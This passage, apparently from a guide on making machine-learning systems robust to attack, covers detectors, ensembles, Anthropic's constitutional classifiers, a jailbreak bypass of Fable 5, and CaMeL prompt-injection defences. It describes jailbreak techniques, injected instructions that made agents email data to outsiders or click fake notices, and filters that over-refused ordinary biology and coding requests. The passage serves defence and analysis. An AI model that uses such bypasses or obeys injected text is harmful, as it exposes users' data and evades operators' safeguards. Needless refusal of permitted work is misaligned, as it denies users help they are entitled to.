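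However, the guarantee covers only changes up to R, with distance measured as He and colleagues measured it. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of photographs at a distance of 0.5. An attacker could use up that distance by changing a single colour value by half its range. If the change is spread evenly over a typical 224 × 224 colour image, each colour value can move by about a third of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Rotating a picture or adding twelve pages to a document usually goes far beyond such a limit. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions of smoothing that cover other kinds of change, and several negative results about the method.

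The guarantee also means only that the smoothed model's answer is stable, not that it is correct, and a wrong answer may be very stable. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack by the distance over which smoothing certifies the wrong answer.

The other drawback is the computation needed to run the system. Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the system estimates it from a sample, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. The table uses σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, and assumes the best case, in which every noisy copy gets the same answer.

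| Noisy copies | Lowest plausible p | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.1% | 0.00 |
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |

If one run of the mail filter takes five milliseconds, checking a million attachments once takes about 1.4 hours on one machine. Checking each attachment 1,000 times would take 58 machines a full day. *CEAR* (2026) applies smoothing to several different networks and reports larger guaranteed distances than earlier ensembles, but each extra network adds computing time.

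Random noise is also a poor fit for programs and PDFs, because it may stop them from opening. Malware detectors can use a different kind of guarantee. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) builds detectors around a function that can only increase. In the toy filter, this would mean banning negative weights, so that added text could never lower the score. But a document with one script would then always score 1.1, and the filter would also block harmless forms that contain a script. The paper's experiments show the same trade-off between robustness and detection performance.

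### When an ensemble earns its cost

An ensemble helps most when its members use different evidence. The mail provider could combine its content filter with a model that opens each file in an isolated environment and monitors its behaviour. Added prose lowers the content score but doesn't change what the script does. If the content filter misses 60% of altered files, the behaviour model misses 20%, and the failures are independent, 12% get past both, or six files a day instead of the 30 that get past the content filter alone.

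An attacker can still try to hide the behaviour, for instance by making the script wait. But this takes different work from adding text, and the attacker has to succeed at both with the same file. The owner still has to check that the defences are independent, since Skylight reported that none of CylancePROTECT's other defences stopped the altered files.

Before paying for a second model, the provider can roughly check whether it would help by counting the files that both models miss. Suppose the content filter and a candidate each miss 600 of the red team's 1,000 files. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 360 of the same files. If they share 550 misses, the candidate adds little. If they share 360 or fewer, the red team should then attack the combination directly, because the stored files were made to fool only one model.

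Content models can run in parallel, so users wait only for the slowest one, but the provider pays to run them all. Watching how a file behaves is much slower. If it takes a minute per file, checking a million attachments a day would occupy about 694 machines and delay every message with an attachment.

Watching only some of the files would save money. It would be safer to select them by something the attack needs, such as a script, than by a borderline score from the content filter, because a competent attacker pushes that score far below the threshold and the dangerous files would skip the second check. If 3% of attachments contain a script, watching all of those would take about 21 machines.

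The same problem can arise wherever several components depend on one model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that Gmail's malware classifier depends partly on a single neural network, and that transferred attacks could fool this network by changing a few bytes of a file. Fairly simple defences increased the network's robustness by 75%, even against an attacker who trained more models in exactly the same way.

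Each model added to an ensemble increases the maintenance work. In experiments by Pang and colleagues, one pass through the training data took 204 seconds for five networks and 692 seconds for twenty, and enforcing diversity added roughly another 10%. Computing is easier to budget for than the other work each model requires, which includes its own training data, thresholds and regression tests, and someone who understands its false alarms. Changing any one model can alter the combined decision, so the provider has to repeat the adaptive test on the whole ensemble.

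## Can a detector placed around the model stop the attack?

The mail provider could also leave its filter as it is and add a detection layer that looks for altered files. It can build the detector without retraining the filter, test it on live mail, and switch it off if it causes trouble. But the detector will raise false alarms, and an attacker who knows about it can try to evade it along with the filter.

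### Where a detector can look

An input filter examines an input before the main model acts on it. The mail provider's filter might look for long stretches of text that no reader would see. For a language model, the filter might be a second, smaller model that checks each prompt for requests about nerve agents. Because an input filter checks only the request, it can miss one whose meaning becomes clear only in the answer.

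An output filter checks what the model produces. It suits language models because a harmful answer has to contain the harmful information in some form, however innocent the prompt looked. A malware classifier produces only a score, so an output filter has very little to check.

Detectors can also work inside the model. As a neural network processes an input, it calculates intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether something is wrong. Running it takes almost no extra computation, because the network has already calculated the activations. But adding a probe requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model through an online service usually doesn't have.

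A monitor that tracks many queries looks for patterns that don't show up in any single input. The outsider in the red team's finding sends altered files to their own account to see which ones arrive. The provider could flag any account that receives twenty nearly identical documents in a week, each with a little more text than the last. An attacker can then spread 1,000 trial files over 100 accounts, and the provider has to work out that the accounts belong to the same person.

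Monitoring also requires the owner to keep data that users might prefer it to delete. Anthropic keeps customer data from its language model Claude Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledges that this policy hurts the company's relationship with customers.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the mail provider buys a detector that catches 70% of the altered attachments its filter misses and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Of the 30 altered attachments that get past the filter each day, the detector catches 21. It also flags 999 of the 999,000 harmless attachments, so only about 2% of its 1,020 daily alarms are correct.

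The cause is the base rate, the share of attacks among the files the detector examines. Harmless attachments outnumber the missed files by 33,300 to one. Even if the detector caught all 30, only 2.9% of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real at the original catch rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.002%, or one harmless file in 48,000. Before asking about the catch rate, a buyer should therefore ask what the false positive rate is and how many harmless files the seller used to measure it.

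The harm false alarms do depends on how the provider handles them. If an analyst spends five minutes on each alarm, the provider needs 85 hours of work a day, or about eleven people, who will find one real attack in every 49 files. They will probably start approving flagged files without checking them properly. If the provider blocks every flagged file automatically, it loses 999 legitimate attachments a day. It would do better to send flagged files to a slower check. Opening each of the 1,020 files in an isolated environment for a minute takes one machine 17 hours, and most of the harmless ones are then delivered after a short delay.

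A larger share of the detector's alarms are real during an outbreak. If attackers send 500 altered files a day instead of 50, the filter misses 300, the detector catches 210 of those, and 17% of its alarms are real. The detector may therefore be worth running only in months with an outbreak.

Even with the detector, nine altered files a day get through, or about 3,300 a year. This estimate assumes the detector will still catch 70% of altered files once attackers know about it, and the research on image classifiers gives little reason to expect that.

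### Ten detectors retested

Many researchers turned to detection because it seemed easier than classifying altered images correctly. A detector only has to recognize that something is wrong with an image, not work out what the image shows. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven then-recent papers, all built for image classifiers, and defeated every one.

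One design adds an eleventh category, "attack", to the ten digits that a network recognises, and trains the network on adversarial examples with that label. The network caught 98.5% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know about the change, but every attack succeeded when the attacker had full knowledge and could treat "attack" as one more category to avoid.

The same approach works when the detector is a separate network. Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into a single function and ran an ordinary gradient attack on it. The table shows that this required little extra change to the image, measured as in He and colleagues' study of combined defences.

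| Detector | Images | Caught when the attacker is unaware | Average change needed without it | Average change needed to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "attack" category | Handwritten digits | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that examines the image | Handwritten digits | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Separate network that examines activations | Small photographs | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |

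The 81% came with a false positive rate of 28%, which is too high for almost any practical use. The researchers had first confirmed that the same detector caught 99% of simpler attacks, so how good it looked depended heavily on which attack was used to test it.

Keeping the detector secret didn't help much either. The researchers trained their own version of the eleven-category network on half the training data and left the other half for the defender. Attacks built on their version fooled the defender's network 98% of the time.

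Another detector checked for statistical differences between real and altered images and found a large one for handwritten digits. The difference came from the border, which is almost always perfectly blank in an ordinary digit image, while attacks tended to leave faint marks there. An attacker could leave the border alone, and small photographs showed no such difference. The mail provider could easily make the same mistake if it trains a detector on the red team's 600 files, because the detector may learn to recognise some quirk of the red team's software and miss files made with any other program.

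A detector that compared an image's activations with those of training images from the same category did better on digits. It raised the size of the change an attacker had to make from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to start noticing. On small photographs it failed even against attackers who didn't know it was there, because 80% of the adversarial examples scored as more typical of their category than the originals did.

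One detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the attacks in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it. They traced their failure to the way they had written the attacker's objective, rewrote it, and defeated this detector too. A red team with only a day would probably have stopped after the first attempt and reported a partial success for the defence.

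### From a detector to a classifier

A mathematical result also gives reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector that withstands changes up to a distance e can turn it into a classifier that withstands changes up to e/2. A system withstands changes up to a given distance if it classifies the original input correctly and, for any altered version within that distance, either gives the right answer or raises an alarm.

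Suppose the mail provider had such a system, and it worked on any document in which an attacker had added or removed up to thirty pages. The system flags a document that an attacker has altered by at most fifteen pages. To find out what the document really is, the provider tries every version with up to fifteen pages added or removed until it finds one that the system doesn't flag, and accepts the verdict on that version.

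The search has to succeed, because the original document is among the versions and the system doesn't flag originals. The verdict also has to be right, because every version the provider tries is at most thirty pages away from the original, and within that distance the system either answers correctly or flags the version.

There are only about thirty versions to try with page counts, but the search would take far too long for an image made of thousands of colour values. The resulting classifier is therefore well defined but impossible to run in practice. The main caveat is that a good detector need not be surprising if slow robust classifiers are much easier to build than fast ones. Tramèr leaves that possibility open but thinks it unlikely, because robust classification seems to be limited more by a shortage of training data than by computing power, and the construction needs no extra data.

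He used the proof to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far better than any in existence. One detector's designers claimed 75% accuracy for photographs changed by up to 2.9. This implied a classifier, though a slow one, with 75% accuracy for changes of up to 1.45, when the best known classifier managed 30%. Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks, and later researchers broke several of the detectors. Results for detectors and classifiers with mathematical guarantees closely match the theory. The best guaranteed detector had 37% accuracy on small photographs, and the best guaranteed classifier had 39% against changes half as large.

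Detectors still have some value, since covering changes twice as large is useful. The proof also requires a sensible measure of distance between inputs, and there is no agreed distance between an ordinary question and a jailbreak. In any case, a language model's filter usually has to recognise a dangerous subject, not detect that someone has tampered with a harmless input. If few legitimate users ask about that subject, the owner can block nearly all questions about it without turning away many of them.

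### Filters that learn from written rules

The strongest evidence that detectors can work comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put one filter on the prompts sent to Claude and another on its answers, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both filters are language models that learn from a "constitution", a written list of what to allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what to block, such as purifying restricted chemicals.

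Another language model writes example prompts and answers for every entry on both lists. Software then translates the examples, rewords them and wraps some of them in known jailbreaks, and the filters train on the results. If Anthropic changes the rules, it can generate new examples and retrain. As the model writes an answer, the output filter estimates after each token (a word or part of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If that estimate gets too high, the answer stops.

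To test a prototype, the company invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, in this case a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. It offered up to $15,000 and estimates that 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a method that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One method seemed to succeed at first, but it relied on a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had triggered.

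The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, so nobody could have put it into service.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the contest rewarded only universal jailbreaks, because a method that answers some of the questions would also show worrying gaps. Nine reports did answer more than six of the ten questions at half the detail. Sharma and colleagues argue, in effect, that a person without expertise needs reliable answers at every step of a long process. If each answer has an independent 60% chance of being good enough, all ten will be good enough only 0.6% of the time. That calculation somewhat overstates the defence's strength, because a real attacker can retry the steps that failed.

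The researchers then built a version for practical use, with smaller filters, a longer list of harmless subjects and rules for chemical weapons only. On artificial jailbreak attempts that included methods absent from the training data, the attack success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The system used 23.7% more computing than the model alone.

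The fall from 86% to under 5% was measured on a fixed set of attacks. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration with eight levels. According to The Decoder, participants sent about 300,000 messages over an estimated 3,700 hours, and someone got through all eight levels within six days. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by then, but Anthropic later acknowledged that a participant in its bug bounty had found one.

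### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that had worked against the earlier design. Some attackers split a request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to put back together. Others persuaded the model to answer in code words, which a filter that examined only the answer could not interpret. The new design therefore uses an exchange classifier, which examines the answer together with the prompt.

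This was harder to fool but took 50% more computing than the old pair of filters. The researchers reduced the computing needed by screening traffic in two stages. In the final system, a probe on the model's activations checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a separate filter, and the system combines the two scores. For one mid-sized model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model.

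The errors of the probe and the separate filter are also more independent than those of two separate filters, because the probe and the filter work from different evidence. An ensemble is worth using when its members differ in this way.

In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

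| System | Computing cost compared with the old filters | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output filters | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is the clearest gain. Anthropic puts the final system's extra cost at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the original.

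On a like-for-like basis, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% of traffic with Cunningham and colleagues' reconstruction of the old design to 0.05% with their new one. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which makes the improvement look larger.

The robustness figures are based on very few events. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the old system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer systems together had eight serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, so the new design is probably more robust. Nobody in the test found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage version without the probe, but this took considerable effort and automated tools.

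Anthropic's own staff ran these studies. A separate test by FAR.AI is consistent with their findings, since none of its 1,500 ready-made attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5. However, that result reflects the model's training as well as its filters.

These filters did far better than the ten detectors of 2017, partly because they faced weaker attackers. The red-teamers had no copy of the filters and couldn't calculate a gradient. They also needed answers that were still useful after the disguise. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguising attacks to a hard science test, the model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other.

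The base rate also matters less here. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 blocked exchanges per million, and most of them may well be harmless. But nobody has to investigate a refusal, and the user can rephrase the question, so these refusals are tolerable as long as the blocked subject is rare in ordinary use.

### Fable 5 and the export order

Requests about software security are fairly common in ordinary use. A request to find a flaw in a program may come from an attacker or from the programmer who has to fix it, and this ambiguity led to a dispute between Anthropic and the US government in June 2026.

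On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers that blocked requests related to cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way around one of these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. By Anthropic's account, the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws.

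The government learned of Amazon's report and on 12 June imposed export controls on both models. The order barred access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. In a statement that day, the company said that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that if such a finding justified withdrawing a product, no developer could release a new frontier model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same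 demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic therefore classed the bypass as minor. In its view, the technique had unblocked routine defensive work that Fable 5 refused only as a precaution.

These comparisons are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new. They are weaker evidence about what the same technique might have produced with harder targets, where Fable 5 could have outperformed the other models. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the answer.

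The government evidently took the matter more seriously, but its letter gave no specifics, so outsiders can't easily weigh its reasons. The technology site Techzine criticised both sides. It called the government's response outsized and agreed that the bypass was "minor" at most, though it admitted knowing little about the specifics. It also accused Anthropic of stoking the fears that led to the order, replacing "jailbreak" with the softer word "bypass", and using the episode to write rules for the whole industry. The last charge refers to a proposed scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which Quartz also describes.

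### What the 99% covers

Anthropic responded to the finding by training an improved classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. It left the core model unchanged, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only for a set of approved US organisations.

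Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with Anthropic to analyze and approve Fable 5, according to InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026). The same article cites an industry analyst, Sanchit Vir Gogia, who warned business customers that buying a model through several cloud providers doesn't protect them when a regulator acts against its developer.

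Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The figure covers only the technique in the Amazon report, not jailbreaks in general, as *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also makes clear. In the retest protocol, it corresponds to replaying the finding and perhaps varying it. Anthropic doesn't state how many cases it tried, how much they differed, or whether the testers knew how the new classifier worked.

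Even with the reported technique, an attacker can keep trying. If 1% of attempts got through, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the information revealed in the cases that still get through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, but it gives no figures from those tests.

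The improved classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This is to be expected because the attack technique was a request to fix code, which programmers often make. Anthropic hasn't published the size of the increase. An owner in the same position should measure it separately for the users most likely to notice it. Suppose the extra refusals amount to 0.1% of all traffic but all fall on the 5% of users who debug software. If those users each send as many requests as everyone else, an extra 2% of their requests will be refused.

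Fable 5 already refused many requests by design, including a band of probably harmless ones that Anthropic calls a "safety margin". A jailbreak has to get through this band before it reaches anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Tech Jack Solutions cites an early company figure that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a switch to the older model, but nobody has independently verified it.

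An owner also has to decide whether to tell users when a detector has acted. Telling them gives attackers useful feedback, but if the detector acts silently, honest users get worse answers without knowing why. Fable 5 originally had a hidden safeguard that limited its help with developing advanced language models. After complaints, the company behind the model made the safeguard visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", Fortune (2026) reported.

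### Narrowing the biology classifier

The safety margin was widest in biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked because Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. A pseudonymous tester, seconds0, gave it 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test. The classifiers blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 on virology. They blocked none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The test was small, but the higher block rate for high-school biology than for virology clearly shows that the classifiers responded to something broader than danger.

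On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic rewrote the constitution to spell out harmless uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology questions triggered about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model. Users can now get help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

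This is a reasonable way to introduce a detector when a missed attack could be catastrophic. The owner starts with a filter that blocks far too much, releases the product for everyone else, and narrows the filter as it learns which refusals were unnecessary. The burden falls on legitimate users in the blocked field, in this case for about two months, minus the weeks when the model was offline.

The 85% covers only one of the two errors a detector can make. Anthropic states that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use requests but gives no rate for the harmful ones it misses. Better training could produce the drop in refusals, but so could raising the score at which the classifier acts, which would also let more dangerous requests through. To tell which happened, an outsider would need the share of harmful requests blocked before and after the change, measured with jailbreaks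 built against the new version.

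## When is it better to change the system than the model?

A malicious attachment that gets past a mail filter does no harm until someone opens it. The mail provider can therefore limit the harm without changing the filter, for example by opening attachments in an isolated environment where a script can't reach the user's computer. Security teams call this a compensating control, because it compensates for a weakness that stays in the model.

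### Is a robust model worth its price?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should change the system first. Their cost model uses A for the accuracy of the ordinary model, p for the share of inputs that are attacks, and z for the accuracy that a robust model gives up. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes no more errors on attacks than on anything else. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

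z = A × p

If the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, a drop of no more than 0.95 percentage points. The cost of training it is another reason not to use it.

The result changes a lot when some errors do more harm than others. The mail provider lets 30 altered files through each day. A fix that stopped all 30 but blocked another 999 harmless attachments would do as much good as harm if one delivered malicious file did as much damage as about 33 blocked harmless ones, and it could easily do far more. Raff and colleagues make the same point about loans. An honest borrower may return money paid out by mistake, while a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. So the formula alone doesn't support their advice to most companies, which also depends on attacks being rare and on a cheaper measure stopping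 them.

Eykholt and colleagues look for simpler remedies in eight published cases. In one, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face recognition, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key would have made the face check much less important. In another, researchers evaded a spam filter made by the security firm Proofpoint. The filter attached the model's outputs to the headers of scanned emails, so the researchers could collect them and train a copy. Proofpoint could stop exposing those outputs without changing the model.

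Cylance is the exception among the eight. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the only viable remedies there, because home users could buy the product and an attacker could study it in private. They also recommend robust models for suppliers whose models end up in other companies' products, and for cases where a successful attack pays very well or the attacker has great resources, as with banks and governments.

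Eight cases are weak evidence that attacks are rare, since a successful evasion usually goes unnoticed. The 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me suggest that identity checks, at least, are attacked constantly. The advice to look for a cheaper remedy first is sounder, provided someone can intervene between the wrong decision and the harm. A bank can hold a payment before it leaves. But if a language model explains how to make a nerve agent, the answer is itself the harm, and a malicious program may run moments after antivirus software approves it. In those cases the owner still needs a better model or a good filter.

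### Controls around the decision

The simplest control is to give the model fewer privileges. The attack on Gemini's calendar would have failed if the assistant hadn't been allowed to edit events while summarising an invitation. Similarly, if the agent that sent a resignation letter had only been able to save drafts, the user would have found a strange draft instead. This restriction is less convenient because the user has to press "send".

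Asking for confirmation keeps the function but interrupts the user. Tallam and Miller propose three levels of approval in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). The assistant reads calendars without asking, requests a quick confirmation before it moves a file based on untrusted data, and needs stronger approval before it sends an email or transfers money. They work for a security company and did not test the scheme, but it addresses the problem that people stop reading prompts they see too often. If an assistant asks 20 times a day and the user faces one real attack a year, 7,299 of 7,300 prompts are false alarms. The prompt should also show the actual recipient and text, since a hijacked model might describe the action misleadingly.

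Human review above a value threshold limits the size of a single loss. Suppose a bank's fraud model approves payments automatically up to $10,000, and 500 payments a day exceed that. At six minutes each, reviewing them takes 50 hours a day, the work of about seven people. A fraudster who fools the model can steal at most $10,000 per payment, but may send ten payments of $9,900, so the threshold has to apply to the total an account sends over several days.

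Raff and colleagues also recommend checking a random sample of decisions to estimate an upper limit on how common attacks are. This works poorly when attacks are very rare. The mail provider suspects that one attachment in 20,000 is an altered file. By the rule of three, it would have to check 60,000 random attachments and find no altered files to show that the true share is below one in 20,000.

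Query limits slow down an attacker who has to search for a working input. Eykholt and colleagues ran a black-box attack on a small, adversarially trained image classifier, and the attack needed about 72 queries on average. They then added a detector that checked each query for near-duplicates among the previous 50, and it caught the attacker in 87 of 100 trials. When the attacker inserted 35 rounds of harmless queries between attack rounds, successful attacks rose from 13 to 23, and they report that longer gaps let nearly every attack through. The main benefit of a limit is that these extra queries take time and money.

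A query limit does little against a method that already works. The mail provider's red team got 60% of its files through on the first try, so a daily limit of five files per account would hardly have affected the result. The defender also can't count queries to a model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

The owner can also remove what the attacker controls. If the toy filter ignored page counts, it would block every document with a script, including harmless forms. The provider could instead strip the script and deliver the rest of the document, so the script would not arrive even if the filter was fooled. If 3% of attachments contain scripts, about 30,000 a day would arrive without them. Most recipients would not notice, but forms that depend on scripts would stop working.

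A second source of evidence helps when the attacker can't fake both. A bank that identifies customers by voice can also require them to call from a registered phone, so an attacker needs both a convincing voice and the right phone. This also locks out customers who have lost their phones, so the bank needs another way to identify them that isn't easier to abuse.

### Keeping untrusted text from giving orders

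Language-model agents are harder to secure because they read untrusted text and take actions in the same process. Willison writes that there is no known reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one category of text while safely processing another. He proposed using two models, so that the one that chooses actions never reads the untrusted text. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues turned this idea into a working system called CaMeL.

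Suppose a user asks an agent to find yesterday's meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. A privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program: find the notes, summarise them, send the summary to the colleague.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the notes as a variable that the privileged model never sees.
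3. A quarantined model, which has no access to tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks the data against a policy, such as a ban on sending private notes to people who aren't allowed to read them.

If the notes contain a hidden instruction to email the notes to a stranger, the quarantined model may well follow it, but it can only write a bad summary, because the program has no step that emails a stranger and nothing in the notes can add one. This protection doesn't depend on either model detecting the attack. The attacker can still influence the contents of the summary, which is why CaMeL needs the policies in the fourth step.

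The drawback is that the privileged model has to plan without seeing the data. If the notes turn out to be in another folder, an ordinary agent can look there, but CaMeL can do so only if its program already allows for it. Tallam and Miller repeat an early figure that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test that simulates email, banking, travel and messaging tools. Later results have depended heavily on the model. In *AgentSys* (2026), which used the small model GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped every attack but cut success on ordinary AgentDojo tasks to less than half of the 63.5% achieved without a defence.

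CaMeL lowers task success less for newer models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four specialist agents. Putting CaMeL around each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

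They also found that an attack could succeed even when every agent ran CaMeL correctly. In one test, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. The coordinating agent received the summary as untrusted data, then pasted it into its instructions to a second agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The second agent therefore followed an instruction hidden in the applicant database and emailed the data to an outsider as well.

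Peters-Gill and colleagues repaired this by making agents pass instructions and data separately. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL around each agent and none with the repair. The repair lowered performance on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points on average. However, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. The attacks were not adaptive, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is safe by itself, but adding CaMeL to such a model would mainly protect against attacks that nobody has tried yet. That seems sensible for an agent that can move money but excessive for one that suggests restaurants.

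Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are a harder case, because the planner can't know what the screen will show. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026), the planner wrote out alternatives in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo. With the most capable agent tested, the system kept up to 57% of the unprotected performance when the best of five attempts counted, but only 28% on a single attempt. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

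An attacker could still choose which of the planned branches the agent followed. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. CaMeL allowed the click because clicking a cookie notice was part of the plan. A policy can forbid emailing a stranger, but a policy for clicks is difficult to write because a click's effect depends on what is on the screen.

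Good policies are hard to write in general. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that no adaptive attack in AgentDojo succeeded against another design for restricting agents. But that test used ideal rules for each task, which an owner would have to write or generate.

### Output checks in ordinary code

Sometimes the rule is simple enough to enforce with a few lines of code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which three secrets, such as an access token, were put into the hidden instructions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second copy of the model made ten attacks per round to extract them and learned from the responses. The table shows how long each defence lasted before a nearly complete leak.

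| Defence | Rounds until a nearly complete leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input for attacks | 39 |
| Rules such as "never reveal credentials" | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Giving the hidden instructions higher priority | 247 |
| Stating the security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Checking the output in code | None in 500 |

After 25 rounds, every defence in the table except the output check had begun to leak, with worst scores between 0.05 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 means full disclosure. Stating the rules at both ends of the prompt had scored only 0.05, so a short test would have made that defence look much stronger than it was. The output check blocks any answer that shares a piece of text with the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues ran it three more times alone and three times with the other defences, and found no leaks. They give the total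 as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000. When they removed the check from the combined defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but only small fragments.

The count of zero leaks is less impressive than it looks, because the output check and the program that counted leaks both searched for exact text. If the model had written a token backwards or spelled it out letter by letter, the check would have let it through and the program wouldn't have counted it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both miss encoded and reworded leaks. Most of these researchers work for Swept AI, which sells the kind of testing tools the paper recommends. The experiment is good evidence that instructions to a model won't protect a secret from a persistent attacker, but it doesn't show that nobody could get the secret past the output check.

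This kind of output check also works only if code can recognise the secret. An access token is easy to check for because it is a fixed string that the owner knows. A confidential merger plan or instructions for making a weapon can be worded in many ways, which is why Anthropic uses learned filters for weapon instructions. A blocked answer also confirms an attacker's correct guess, so short codes need a limit on attempts. Deep and colleagues recommend a better approach, which is to keep secrets out of the prompt altogether. If a separate service holds the token and makes the call, the model can't leak the token because it never receives it.

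### Who does the work

A company that rents a language model may have no option but to change the system around it. But much of that work falls to people who never saw the red team's finding. At the mail provider, one team would run the isolated environment, another would change the mail program, and support staff would answer customers whose forms had stopped working.

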